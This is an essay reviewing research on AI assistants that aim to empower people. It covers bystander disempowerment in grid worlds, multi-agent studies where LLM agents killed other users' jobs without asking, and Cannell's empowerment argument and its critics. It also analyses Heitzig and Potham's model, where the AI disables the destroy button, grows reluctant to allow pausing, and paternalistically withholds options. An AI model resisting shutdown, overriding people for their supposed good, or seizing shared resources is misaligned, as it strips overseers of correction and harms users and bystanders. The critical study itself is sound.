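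These results show that people liked an assistant that interrupted them less, but they don't clearly show that it gave them more control. Its suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's, and people might also have liked an untrained assistant with equally short suggestions. Multiplying the averages suggests that people accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total from the trained assistant, roughly 17 versus 21. The reported results don't cover whether participants wrote better programs.

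### Whether unpredictable choices are the important ones

Ellis and colleagues want an assistant to "cede control when there are important decisions to be made", but their rule makes it stop when the text becomes hard to predict. Text can be hard to predict when no important decision is being made, and an important decision can come up where the text is easy to predict.

Variable names are often hard to predict and almost never matter, but the rule still makes the assistant stop at them, much as empowerment counts all sixteen colours of pill. This is a minor problem in a coding assistant, since typing a name takes a second.

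Predictable decisions that matter are a more serious problem. Suppose someone is writing a program that decides who qualifies for a benefit, and nearly every similar program rounds a person's income up. A language model can easily predict that line, so the assistant will write it, and the programmer may never notice that they had a choice. If nine in ten patients of Ana's age refuse a treatment like hers, an assistant following the stricter threshold could write "I have decided to refuse" in a letter to her doctor because the sentence is predictable, even though it is the most important one in the letter.

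The programmer can always reject a suggestion, and Ana can delete the sentence. This safeguard works best when suggestions are short enough to read. It protects people less when they are in a hurry or haven't thought about the question before, which is also when a ready-made answer is most likely to replace a decision.

Predictability is probably a decent guide to importance in competition programming, where the unpredictable part is often the choice of method. According to the paper, ordinary code may need a better way of estimating what people will write. For decisions outside programming, an assistant would also need some idea of what is at stake. For example, it could stop before any step that is hard to reverse, even a predictable one. That would require a judgement about consequences, which the threshold rule doesn't need.

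### Helping one person at another's expense

All of these assistants helped one person in a setting with no one else in it. If an AI secures Ana the last place in a clinical trial, another patient, whom the AI has never heard of, loses the chance to take part. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment, which occurs when an assistant's help for one person reduces the control of someone it was not asked to help.

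They studied it on five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and a new goal appears elsewhere whenever they reach one. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps and another to infer and serve the user's goal. Neither training objective included the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

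| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants caused these losses in several ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, stood on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the game. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In some layouts, the bystander began the game trapped in a corner by a box. An assistant could easily have moved the box but didn't, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

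Yang and colleagues give a general condition for when such losses accumulate. An action is a trade-off if it increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's by at least δ, both now and over the steps that follow. If the assistant makes η more trade-offs than the reference assistant, and everything else it does differently increases the bystander's empowerment by at most ε, then the bystander loses at least ηδ − ε. For example, ten extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits, with other gains of at most 1.5 bits, leave the bystander at least 0.5 bits worse off. The condition is correct but not very useful for prediction, because nobody knows how often an assistant will make such trade-offs until it has been trained.

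The assistant's objective made a very large difference when the assistant could freeze the bystander, but little difference when it could only move the boxes beside it. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's prospects as if the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for the interference and had less reason to prevent it. If they are right, the bystander was safer because of this simplification, not because the assistant gave any weight to the bystander's freedom, and a more accurate model of the bystander might remove the protection.

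All the percentages depend on the reference assistant, which takes random actions. A random assistant that can move boxes will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident. An assistant that leaves the bystander in the corner therefore counts as disempowering them, though it would count as harmless compared with an assistant that did nothing. Both comparisons are defensible. Leaving someone trapped seems like a failure if an AI is strong enough to free them with almost no effort, but it is a different failure from trapping them. The percentages also count the layouts in which the bystander lost some control, without showing how much they lost.

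The results also depend on the choice of layouts. In a further set of 110, where the players had to pick up a key before they could enter a goal, an assistant that empowered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. Yang and colleagues trained another assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It left the bystander with more empowerment than the user-only assistant did in 52% of those 106 layouts, and made no significant difference in the rest. But this assistant's training led the user to reach fewer goals, and the method requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander could take.

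### Language models that share resources

Tests with language models have since found similar conflicts in more realistic settings. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave AI agents 77 scenarios in which several users wanted something from a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent served all the users or each user had their own agent.

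In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents killed or cut back other users' jobs without asking, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually completed more valuable work overall than other runs of the same scenario. This makes the behaviour harder to eliminate, because training agents on total output would reward it.

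Other losses came from poor communication. In tasks where agents arranged a group meal or trip, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. At least one agent acted against the request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

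These agents were trying to complete tasks, not to empower anyone, and the study measured finished work and honoured requests rather than control. It still supports Yang's finding that assistants differ a great deal in how they treat other people, and shows that a simple procedure can prevent some of the damage. The problem extends beyond shared budgets. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and found that assistants built around one user also affect people who never chose to use them, for example by drawing sensitive conclusions about those people.

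### Ends that someone fixed in advance

In every experiment with an empowering assistant, the researchers chose what the people or programs receiving help would aim for. They set the goal squares, the flags, the dishes and the test cases. This was sensible, because fixed goals make it easy to count successes. The studies therefore tested whether an assistant can help people reach goals that the assistant doesn't know. None of them gave people time to form their own goals, or measured what they came to want.

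Ana has no such fixed end, so an assistant could do very well on every test described here and still be bad for her. It might give her so many options that she puts off the decision indefinitely, or handle so many of her affairs that she stops thinking about them. The Lunar Lander players spent 50 short games with each copilot, and the programmers spent at most 15 minutes with each assistant, so neither study could have detected a change that takes months.

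Theoretical work suggests that the length of a trial could matter a great deal. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser whose messages can make a person more reliant on its advice. In one worked example, an adviser that seeks approval in each round has no reason to build up reliance if the relationship lasts fifteen rounds, but does if it lasts sixteen. The exact threshold is specific to that example, but a short trial of such an adviser could look safe and reveal nothing about how it would behave over a longer relationship. The paper models only how far people follow advice, and leaves changes in what they want to future work.

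Sharma and colleagues have called for interviews with users and for studies that follow them across many conversations. Researchers could also test process-based help more directly by recruiting people who are undecided about a real choice, such as whether to change career. They could randomly assign participants an assistant that supplies information and options, one that recommends what it predicts they will eventually want, or no assistant. They could ask participants about their aims before, during and a year or more after the decision.

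Such a study would show whether the assistants changed what people wanted, but it would be harder to tell whether a change was an improvement. If people with one assistant became more ambitious than people with another, they might have learned what they were capable of, or the assistant might have talked them into it.

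## When more options and more power leave people worse off

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), by Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who writes about AI and the brain, argued that an AI can be safe just by empowering people, without learning their values in detail. If he is right, the assistants that moved blocks and opened doors already had roughly the right objective. Critics on LessWrong responded with cases in which more power would be bad for the person who received it, and philosophers had described others long before.

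### Cannell's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Nearly every long-term goal is easier to reach with more health, wealth, knowledge and influence. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence.
2. People's particular values differ and change, so a detailed model of them becomes less reliable the further ahead an AI plans.
3. Over a long enough period, the plan that gives a person the most future options is therefore close to the plan that best serves whatever they turn out to value.
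4. An AI can estimate someone's options without knowing their goals. A capable AI will learn to do this for its own planning anyway.
5. So an AI can serve people's long-term values by maximizing their options.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Let *V* be how much a person values the state of the world *w* at time *t*, *P* how much power they have in it, and γ a discount factor that is closer to 1 the more the distant future counts. Cannell claims that as γ approaches 1, the plan that maximizes Σ γᵗ *P*(*w*ₜ) becomes nearly the same as the plan that maximizes Σ γᵗ *V*(*w*ₜ), for a wide range of values a person might hold.

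On this view, a selfish AI and an altruistic one differ mainly in whose power they maximize. Cannell pointed out that the two would behave alike at first, because the altruistic one would also need power of its own to empower people.

As early evidence, he cites a grid-world experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues. An assistant that looked far enough ahead opened a door for another player and got out of the way, so the player could collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel. An assistant with a shorter horizon blocked the tunnel, because the player would have few places to go inside it.

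### Things people want for their own sake

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety and neuroscience researcher, replied in comments and then in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). He accepts that fun, friendship and curiosity tend to make people more capable, and may have evolved for that reason, but says people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. He imagines a system of automatic contracts that manages cooperation better than trust does. An AI that cared only about people's power might install the system and remove their capacity for friendship. Byrnes would consider that a terrible loss even if people could do more afterwards.

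Cannell answered that an AI could learn a separate model of people's short-term wants, and that any workable scheme needs a conservative idea of whom the AI is empowering, so that it doesn't change people too much. He also thinks that much of what people enjoy, including most video games, already involves gaining control. That last point didn't reassure Byrnes, who argued that fun and power go together in ordinary life, but a strong optimizer would find the cases where they don't.

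Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, argued that an AI that wanted him to be powerful would prefer him to want power as an end in itself, whether he had started out as a decent person or a sadist. He compared changes in a person's values to water flowing downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, but many rivers reach the ocean, and nobody can tell from the ocean where the water came from. Cannell replied that an AI far more capable than people would gain more by producing wealth for them than by changing them. That is a good answer as long as people's own abilities hardly matter. But Cannell also expected that people's minds might eventually limit their power, and that the AI would then try to change some aspects of them.

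### Power that nobody may spend

People usually want money and influence so they can use them. Suppose someone's savings grow by 5% a year and a holiday costs $5,000. An AI that judges the holiday by its effect on their savings thirty years later would count it as a loss of about $21,600. If it looks thirty years ahead again next year, it will object again, so it would never approve of spending the money. Byrnes concluded that an AI that always aims for people to have power later never aims for them to have it now, since having it now includes being free to give it up.

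Cannell replied that maximizing power now serves people's values later, so there has to be a gap in time between the two. For example, designers could build an AI to maximize human power in 2048, with no goal about how people use that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that an AI with this fixed goal wouldn't have the problem he had described.

With the date fixed at 2048, the AI would resist whatever people wanted to spend on their lives before then, and it might also change them in the meantime. In an earlier comment, Byrnes compared an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone with one that spends Monday brainwashing them to be hungrier for power. Both leave the person more powerful from Tuesday on, and he couldn't see how the two would differ under the formula.

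Another commenter brought up the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell thought the game was too short to be informative. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life after the flight, landing safely would give the pilot the most options. He is right about landing, but his argument doesn't cover tourists who want to take a submarine deep into the ocean, or protesters who tie themselves to a tree. Cannell suggested that such people exchange one kind of power for another, since a submarine trip makes a good story to tell friends. He conceded that someone who eats an expensive meal alone simply gives up some power for pleasure, and that an AI would have to learn about such wants separately. These wants are the reason for "almost" in his title, and they are a large exception, because people gain power mostly for what they eventually do with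 it.

### A considered wish to die

The commenter JenniferRM imagined someone who spends 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then decides that this is enough. Cannell agreed that an AI that aimed to empower that person would never want them to give up. He added that the AI might have made the person too powerful to stop, and that an AI empowering humanity as a whole might accept some deaths.

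He then argued that preventing suicide is the right result. Suppose a cosmic ray gives a contented man named Bob a small brain tumour that makes him want to die. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and after it he would probably accept a cure if one existed. Most of the other people Bob might have become would also want to live.

This is persuasive about illness, but JenniferRM's example doesn't involve illness, and some countries permit assisted dying for people whom doctors can't cure. JenniferRM objected that a design has failed if people have to bargain with an AI or overpower it to get something they might validly want. Cannell later acknowledged that his convergence claim doesn't hold for someone who wants to die. His defence also depends on idealized preferences, since it appeals to what an earlier Bob would have wanted and what many possible Bobs would agree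 on, even though his proposal was supposed to make such preferences largely unnecessary.

### Dangerous tools and predictable mistakes

People often restrict their own options by putting fences at the top of stairs, limiting the sale of dangerous drugs, and designing electrical sockets to hide the live wires. When another critic raised these examples, Cannell answered that such restrictions increase a person's options overall, because death, disability and addiction remove far more options than the restrictions do.

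The critic replied that this calculation works only if the AI expects people to make mistakes, because a perfectly rational person would not fall down the stairs. The AI therefore needs a model of human irrationality, and the critic thought that building one involves most of the difficulty of alignment. Cannell thought no such model was necessary, and that if a child doesn't understand what the fence is for, the AI should rely on its own better predictions and put the fence up.

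A prediction of harm is enough reason to stop a toddler from falling, since nobody wants that to happen. But an adult who takes a drug may be making a mistake, or may have weighed the risk and accepted it. Predicting that the drug will shorten their life doesn't show which. To tell the difference, an AI needs some view of which choices are mistakes, and therefore of what the person really wants.

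Yudkowsky once held a position close to Cannell's. He believed that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people many options and do as they asked, but he later called this a foolish idea of his youth. He changed his mind partly because of John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which helpful machines perform any mental surgery a customer requests, and everyone else has to stand by while good people destroy themselves in a rash moment. Yudkowsky proposed that the more dangerous an act is, the more of it people should have to do without help. Someone who wanted to edit their own brain might have to learn the neuroscience first, and by then they might know better. He thought it was harder to justify forbidding people to use powers they had developed themselves than declining to give them such powers before they were wise enough to use them.

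### Help that leaves people nothing to do

One reader of Cannell's essay shared most of his hopes but wanted people to earn their power. The reader compared being given it to playing a video game with a power-up that makes you invincible. When someone else worried that an AI might remove every challenge, Cannell accepted there was a tradeoff, but he mostly discussed people misusing their power, which he didn't consider so bad.

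Yudkowsky treats the loss of challenge more fully in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He imagines an AI that ensures you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned nearly all of the money yourself, but if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen this and given you the full million. Your work made no difference to the total. If the AI had instead given everyone a million dollars and left them alone, it would have interfered less despite giving more, because every dollar you earned would have added to your total, and you would have ended up with $1,999,750.

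An AI that maximized your empowerment would rightly avoid topping up your income to a million whatever you do. Under that policy, no one could tell from your bank balance how hard you worked, and you would have 0 bits of control over it.

Yudkowsky also describes a problem that the original formula for empowerment would not detect. People who believe that help is certain may stop using their own strength, as some heirs to large trust funds do. The formula measures the most influence someone could have, so an heir who has given up trying gets the same score as before. He suggests that an AI could improve the rules of the world and then stop intervening. People don't pray to gravity, because they know it won't make exceptions for them, so they learn how it works and build aeroplanes.

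### Options that do harm without anyone choosing them

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that an extra option can leave someone worse off, even if they are free to ignore it, when other people respond to what that person is able to do. A negotiator who has no authority to make concessions may get a better deal than one who has it, and robbers have little reason to threaten a night cashier who can't open the safe.

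The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1982 that choices also burden the people who have them. They have to spend time and effort deciding, and others can hold them responsible for the result. Once parents can test for a genetic condition, for example, people may blame them for having a child with it.

In 1992, the philosopher David Velleman applied a related idea to euthanasia. Someone who receives a dinner invitation can no longer stay away without declining. Similarly, for a patient who may choose to die, staying alive becomes a decision rather than the default, and relatives who are tired or short of money may expect the patient to justify it. The patient may then be worse off for having the option even if they rightly refuse it, and worse off still if the pressure leads them to accept.

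In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a video game with an always-visible corridor that bypasses every enemy and leads straight to the goal. Players who never use it may still enjoy the game less. He also cites research that losses feel about two to two and a half times as strong as gains, so someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen, giving up thirteen others, may be less happy than someone who chose between two. The evidence for this last effect is weak. One commenter cited later research that found no significant effect of offering more choices.

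An AI with a good enough model of other people could handle Schelling's cases. For example, it would foresee the robbery and keep the key to the safe away from the cashier. Velleman's case is harder to capture with any measure of what people can bring about, because the patient can still reach every outcome that was open before and has lost only the freedom of not having to choose.

### How many options to offer

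People also choose badly when they have too many options. *Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, an article on negotiation, criticizes the standard advice to generate as many options as possible for assuming that negotiators will reliably pick the best one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* builds this kind of error into goal-attainment power, so Heitzig and Potham can calculate how many options an AI should offer.

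In their model, a person chooses among *k* options, each of which leads to a different outcome. Whatever they want, they are e^β times as likely to choose the right option as any particular wrong one. Their chance of choosing correctly is

*C* = e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1)

and their goal-attainment power is log₂(*k* × *C*^ζ), where ζ is the parameter that favours reliability. Adding options increases *k* but lowers *C*. The two effects balance at

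*k* ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6.4, so the AI would offer six options. The table compares this measure with empowerment, which doesn't account for mistakes.

| Options | Chance of choosing correctly | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
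| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

With a limit of about six options, which seems sensible, the person still makes the wrong choice 40% of the time. More careful people do no better. With β = 5, the formula gives about 147 options, a menu few people would want, and they would choose correctly only half the time. A higher ζ shortens the menu, and with ζ = 3 the first person would get three options instead of six.

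An AI that follows the formula can also deny people any choice. Suppose someone choosing between two treatments picks the one they want 70% of the time. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(2 × 0.7²), or −0.03 bits. A single treatment would give them 0 bits, which is higher, so the AI would offer only one. But the AI doesn't know which treatment they want, and if both are equally likely, it will be right only half the time, less often than if the person chose.

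### Asking for confirmation and withholding dangerous means

People sometimes give the wrong order by accident. In another of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person tells an AI to do either A or B. The AI decides in advance how many times it must hear the same answer before it acts, and starts again if the answers differ. Suppose the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. The AI then asks for one confirmation, because this gives the person a capability of getting what they want of 0.964, compared with 0.891 if it obeys at once and 0.958 if it asks for two confirmations.

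It asks for more confirmations as mistakes become more common, but only up to a point. By the same formula, it would ask for two at an error rate of 30% and go back to one at 48%, because someone who errs that often would keep failing to confirm correct orders.

Heitzig and Potham expect an AI to be especially hesitant about irreversible actions, because waiting preserves the person's power to decide. They also expect it to obey eventually, because otherwise the person could never reach the goal. The model only partly supports the second expectation, because it assumes that the AI has committed to acting after a fixed number of confirmations and cares only about the person's immediate power. An AI that cared about later power and had made no such commitment might keep asking for confirmation, for the same reason that Byrnes's AI never approves the holiday.

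They discuss means of self-harm only informally. An AI that cares about someone's future would weigh the power that a dangerous tool gives them now against the power they might lose by hurting themselves with it. It would supply the tool only if it expected that they most probably wouldn't hurt themselves, and it would be even more reluctant to supply tools for harming others.

"Most probably" may understate how cautious such an AI would be. Suppose a person has 10 bits of power for the rest of their life, the AI counts the dead as having 0 bits, the parameters for inequality and uncertainty are all 1, and there is no discounting. A car would give the person one more bit, which doubles the number of goals they can reach. The AI would still refuse them the car if it thought the chance of an immediate fatal crash was above about 1 in 2,000, because the formula gives extra weight to large losses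 of power and death is the largest.

### Pausing or destroying the AI

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether their AI would let people switch it off. In their model, a person has more power while the AI is running than while it isn't. The AI controls whether a pause button and a destroy button work. Each working button adds one bit to the person's power, but pressing it takes away the AI's help, for a while or for good. They find that for most settings, the AI would leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button.

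In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI and 90 without it. The AI allows pausing as long as it expects the person to pause it in fewer than about 1 in 11 steps. It disables the destroy button unless the chance that anyone will press it is negligible.

The figure of 1 in 11 looks too high. Their appendix treats losing ten bits as roughly ten times as bad as losing one, but their objective makes the harm grow exponentially. Applying the objective to the same example, with both inequality parameters set to 1, lowers the threshold to about 1 in 1,000. In either case, the AI becomes less willing to let people pause it as they depend on it more.

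The example also leaves out the main reason for an off switch, which is that the AI might be harmful or mistaken. Here the AI does help, and it knows this. Heitzig and Potham suggest elsewhere that designers could make the AI assume a small chance that it will break down or become corrupted. That would discourage it from making people dependent on it, and should give it more reason to keep the destroy button working.

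### Which of these are paternalistic

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. A short menu needn't be paternalistic, since people can ask what else is available. It becomes paternalistic if the AI hides the remaining options or refuses to provide them.

Asking people to confirm a choice is the easiest safeguard to defend, because it takes little effort and they still decide. But an AI that asked again only when it disliked the answer would be wearing people down.

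Withholding a means of self-harm from an adult who understands the risk is paternalistic, though it may still be justified in a crisis that is likely to pass. Yudkowsky distinguishes withholding a new option from removing an existing one. An AI that declines to invent a dangerous new drug leaves people as free as they were, while one that confiscates their kitchen knives makes them less free. A threshold of 1 in 2,000 would justify doing both far too often.

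Disabling the destroy button is the most serious case, because it removes people's means of correcting everything else the AI does. The person in Heitzig and Potham's model affects nobody else, and the AI overrules them only because it expects them to be less powerful without it. This is paternalistic, unlike stopping someone from destroying an AI that a hospital relies on, which would protect the patients.

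### What the treatment does to Ana's options

If nobody had invented the treatment, Ana would grow old and die. Once an AI offers it, she has a second option. Whichever she chooses, she eventually loses the other for good, so an AI can't settle the matter by avoiding irreversible steps.

The long-term version of goal-attainment power gives a definite but alarming answer. Suppose again that Ana has 10 bits of power in each year she is alive and 0 bits when she is dead, with the same parameters and no discounting. Each year adds 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, to the total if she is alive and 1 if she is dead. A lower total is better. Over the next 300 years, the total is about 0.3 if she accepts the treatment and about 270 if she refuses and dies after thirty years. Her freedom to refuse adds only one bit of power in the year she decides, which lowers the total by about 0.001. On these numbers, the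 AI would take that freedom away if it thought the chance of her using it was more than about 4 in a million.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If the AI stops counting Ana once she is dead, refusal gives a total of only 0.03, and the AI would prefer her to die. If it keeps counting her but gives each year half the weight of the one before, her death in thirty years carries little weight, and the AI would protect her right to refuse. Ana's situation is the same in both cases, so whether the treatment looks like a gain or a loss depends on the designer's choices about discounting and whom to count.

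None of these totals includes the change in Ana's temperament. She can bring about as much with the treatment as without it, so by this measure she is equally well off either way, even if after the treatment she no longer cares about what she wanted to do with a longer life.

Asking her to confirm her refusal would catch a mistake or a passing mood. It wouldn't help with her real difficulty, because she would refuse every time, and she won't have the reasons that would change her mind for another fifty years. A reversible trial dose would help much more, because she could learn something before committing herself.

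Even the offer has a downside that the AI can't undo. It makes growing old a choice, so if Ana does grow old, her family can ask her why she chose to.

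## Whether helping people choose avoids choosing an idealization

An AI that acts on what Ana would want has to choose between the informed woman of 60, who refuses the treatment, and the woman of 110, who accepts it. An AI that gives her the means to decide seems to leave that choice to her. As an argument, this runs:

1. To act on someone's idealized preferences, an AI has to use a particular idealization.
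2. Plausible idealizations can disagree, and the person's present attitudes may not settle which of them is right.
3. An AI that only supplies information, time, resources and options does not have to use any idealization.
4. So process-based help avoids the problem of choosing one.

Philosophers had worked out most of the case against relying on idealized preferences before anyone proposed building them into an AI. The weaker part of the argument is the claim that giving people the means to reflect and choose requires no idealization.

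### Full-information accounts of a person's good

According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the philosophers who developed or endorsed such accounts. These accounts explain why someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water gains nothing by drinking it, even though they want to drink it.

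Brandt thought a desire was rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. A LessWrong article co-written by crazy88 explains why it is useful to ask what the informed version would want for the actual person, rather than for itself. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed counterpart already knows, so has no wish to look it up.

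Each account therefore specifies a procedure, and the procedures could lead to different advice for Ana. If she pictured the facts about ageing every day for a month, she might be as attached to her temperament as before, and that attachment would then be rational by Brandt's test. An adviser who also knew what it was like to live for centuries with the new temperament might tell her to accept the treatment.

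### What the critics found

Brandt's requirement of vividness leaves room for disagreement. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that people can represent the same facts in different ways, such as in words or pictures, and that what they then want may depend on which they use. A table of survival rates and a film of a happy 200-year-old could both be accurate and still shift Ana's preferences in opposite directions.

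*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and a co-author explain, one of Sobel's objections is that a person's idealized self changes over time, so each person has many advisers, who may disagree. Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them. Because one life can spoil a person's ability to judge the next, the adviser would have to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that someone with so many conflicting memories could weigh the lives fairly, or even stay sane. He also worried that an adviser used to near-perfection might regard an ordinary life much as people regard severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

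The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two further problems, which Norlin (1995) summarized in a review. First, to appreciate every possible life, an adviser needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. Someone without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for them, just as a person who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie to please an imaginary self who loves it. Second, Rosati doubted that such an adviser could exist. Choosing a life of sympathy over a life of obtuseness changes your tastes, unlike choosing peach ice cream over liquorice. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer either. Ana's choice is like the one between lives, because the treatment would change the temperament she uses to judge it.

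These objections have answers. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. Rosati's complaint about the adviser's authority assumes that a person's good must be something they can care about, and Sarch (2010) argues that all five of Rosati's arguments for that assumption fail. Rosati also held that full-information accounts can't properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motives. Beaulieu replied in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals can count among those motives. That seems right, but it doesn't help Ana much if she admires serenity and also wants to stay as she is.

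It is also unclear whether living a life makes someone a better judge of it. In the comments on crazy88's article *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky observed that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. Similarly, an AI could be certain that Ana would be grateful for the treatment afterwards without knowing whether her gratitude should count as a reason to give it to her.

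Coherent extrapolated volition is easier to defend than the philosophers' accounts because, as Crazy88 and a co-author note, it is a method for finding out roughly what people value, not a definition of value, so it doesn't have to be right in every case. They suggest simulating versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths, then letting some of these versions vote and trade in a parliament, so that no single adviser has to live every life. But someone has to choose the members, and they admit that if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, random selection could produce a mad majority. The result from a parliament of Anas could also depend on how many seats the designer gave to each age, which is the same problem that any other advice about Ana has.

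### Why improve on people's actual wants

The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks people's wants determine their good should prefer idealized wants to actual ones. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if people's wants determine their good, it is unclear what idealizing those wants would correct.

Sobel had earlier attacked full-information accounts, but he defended idealizing against this objection. He argued that more information gives people a more accurate idea of what their options are like. A careful test of ice cream has the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, and whoever designs the test doesn't need to know which flavour the taster will prefer. This is a good reason to tell Ana what happened to other patients. The argument is harder to apply to fifty years of growing older, which might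 improve her understanding of the options but might also change her tastes.

### Carlsmith on idealized values

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks what could make one idealization the right one. People's beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, so an AI can't just add knowledge and leave their goals alone, as it could if the goals were stored separately in their heads. An idealization is supposed to produce coherent values from this mixture. Nobody can test an idealization by checking whether it preserved the person's values, because the idealization determines what those values are.

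Full information is a less neutral standard than it sounds, because a mind that had it would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong. Information alone also can't settle how much weight he should give to elegant principles when they conflict with his intuitions.

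He allows that different procedures might converge, or at least agree on a lot. For example, none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks. So idealizations disagree only about some questions, but Ana's is one of them, which is enough for the argument.

Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to create their values by choosing, because they have no finished self to discover. When a friend worried that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes. If he is right, that is a strong reason to let Ana decide. An AI might predict her choice perfectly, but the prediction would not bind her until she made the choice or agreed to follow the prediction.

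### Where the choice comes back

Sometimes an AI can help without using an idealization. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could measure which topping they enjoy most, or predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. It could also let them pick their own topping and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

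That works because every topping is available and almost everyone agrees about poison. When the AI must decide what to make available, it needs a way to compare possible goals. The AI in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* weights them all equally, because Heitzig and Potham assume this neutrality as an axiom. Such an AI ranks its actions exactly as if it believed every goal on its list were equally likely. The objective also has six parameters that Heitzig and Potham call normative, including one for how strongly to protect people with little power. These choices all involve value judgements, but none of them specifies what Ana would want under better conditions. She can still pursue a goal that the AI weighted too lightly, though she will get less help with it.

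Setting the time horizon comes closer to choosing between the two Anas. If ζ = 2 and Heitzig and Potham's discount factor is 0.99 a year, a goal that she is certain to reach, but only after fifty years, counts 37% as much as one she can reach today. With a factor of 0.9, it counts only about 0.003% as much. A separate factor determines how much weight the AI gives to the power she will have later. If both factors were 0.9, the AI would have almost no reason to keep anything in reserve for the woman of 110.

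The AI also needs a model of how Ana would behave for each goal she might have. If she books the treatment and then cancels, one model might imply that she wants a longer life but lost her nerve, while another might imply that she thought it over and refused. Wright's *Humanity Compatible* (2023) discusses a patient who declines a treatment out of fear of pain, despite knowing that it would be good for them overall. Wright warns that an AI designed to satisfy people's preferences over their whole lives might decide that the patient really wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate them into having it. The AI should instead respect the patient's decision before helping with the fear. This order is sensible, but it depends on a theory of what people are like. Wright takes hers from Immanuel Kant, who held that people can act for moral reasons and not just to get what they want.

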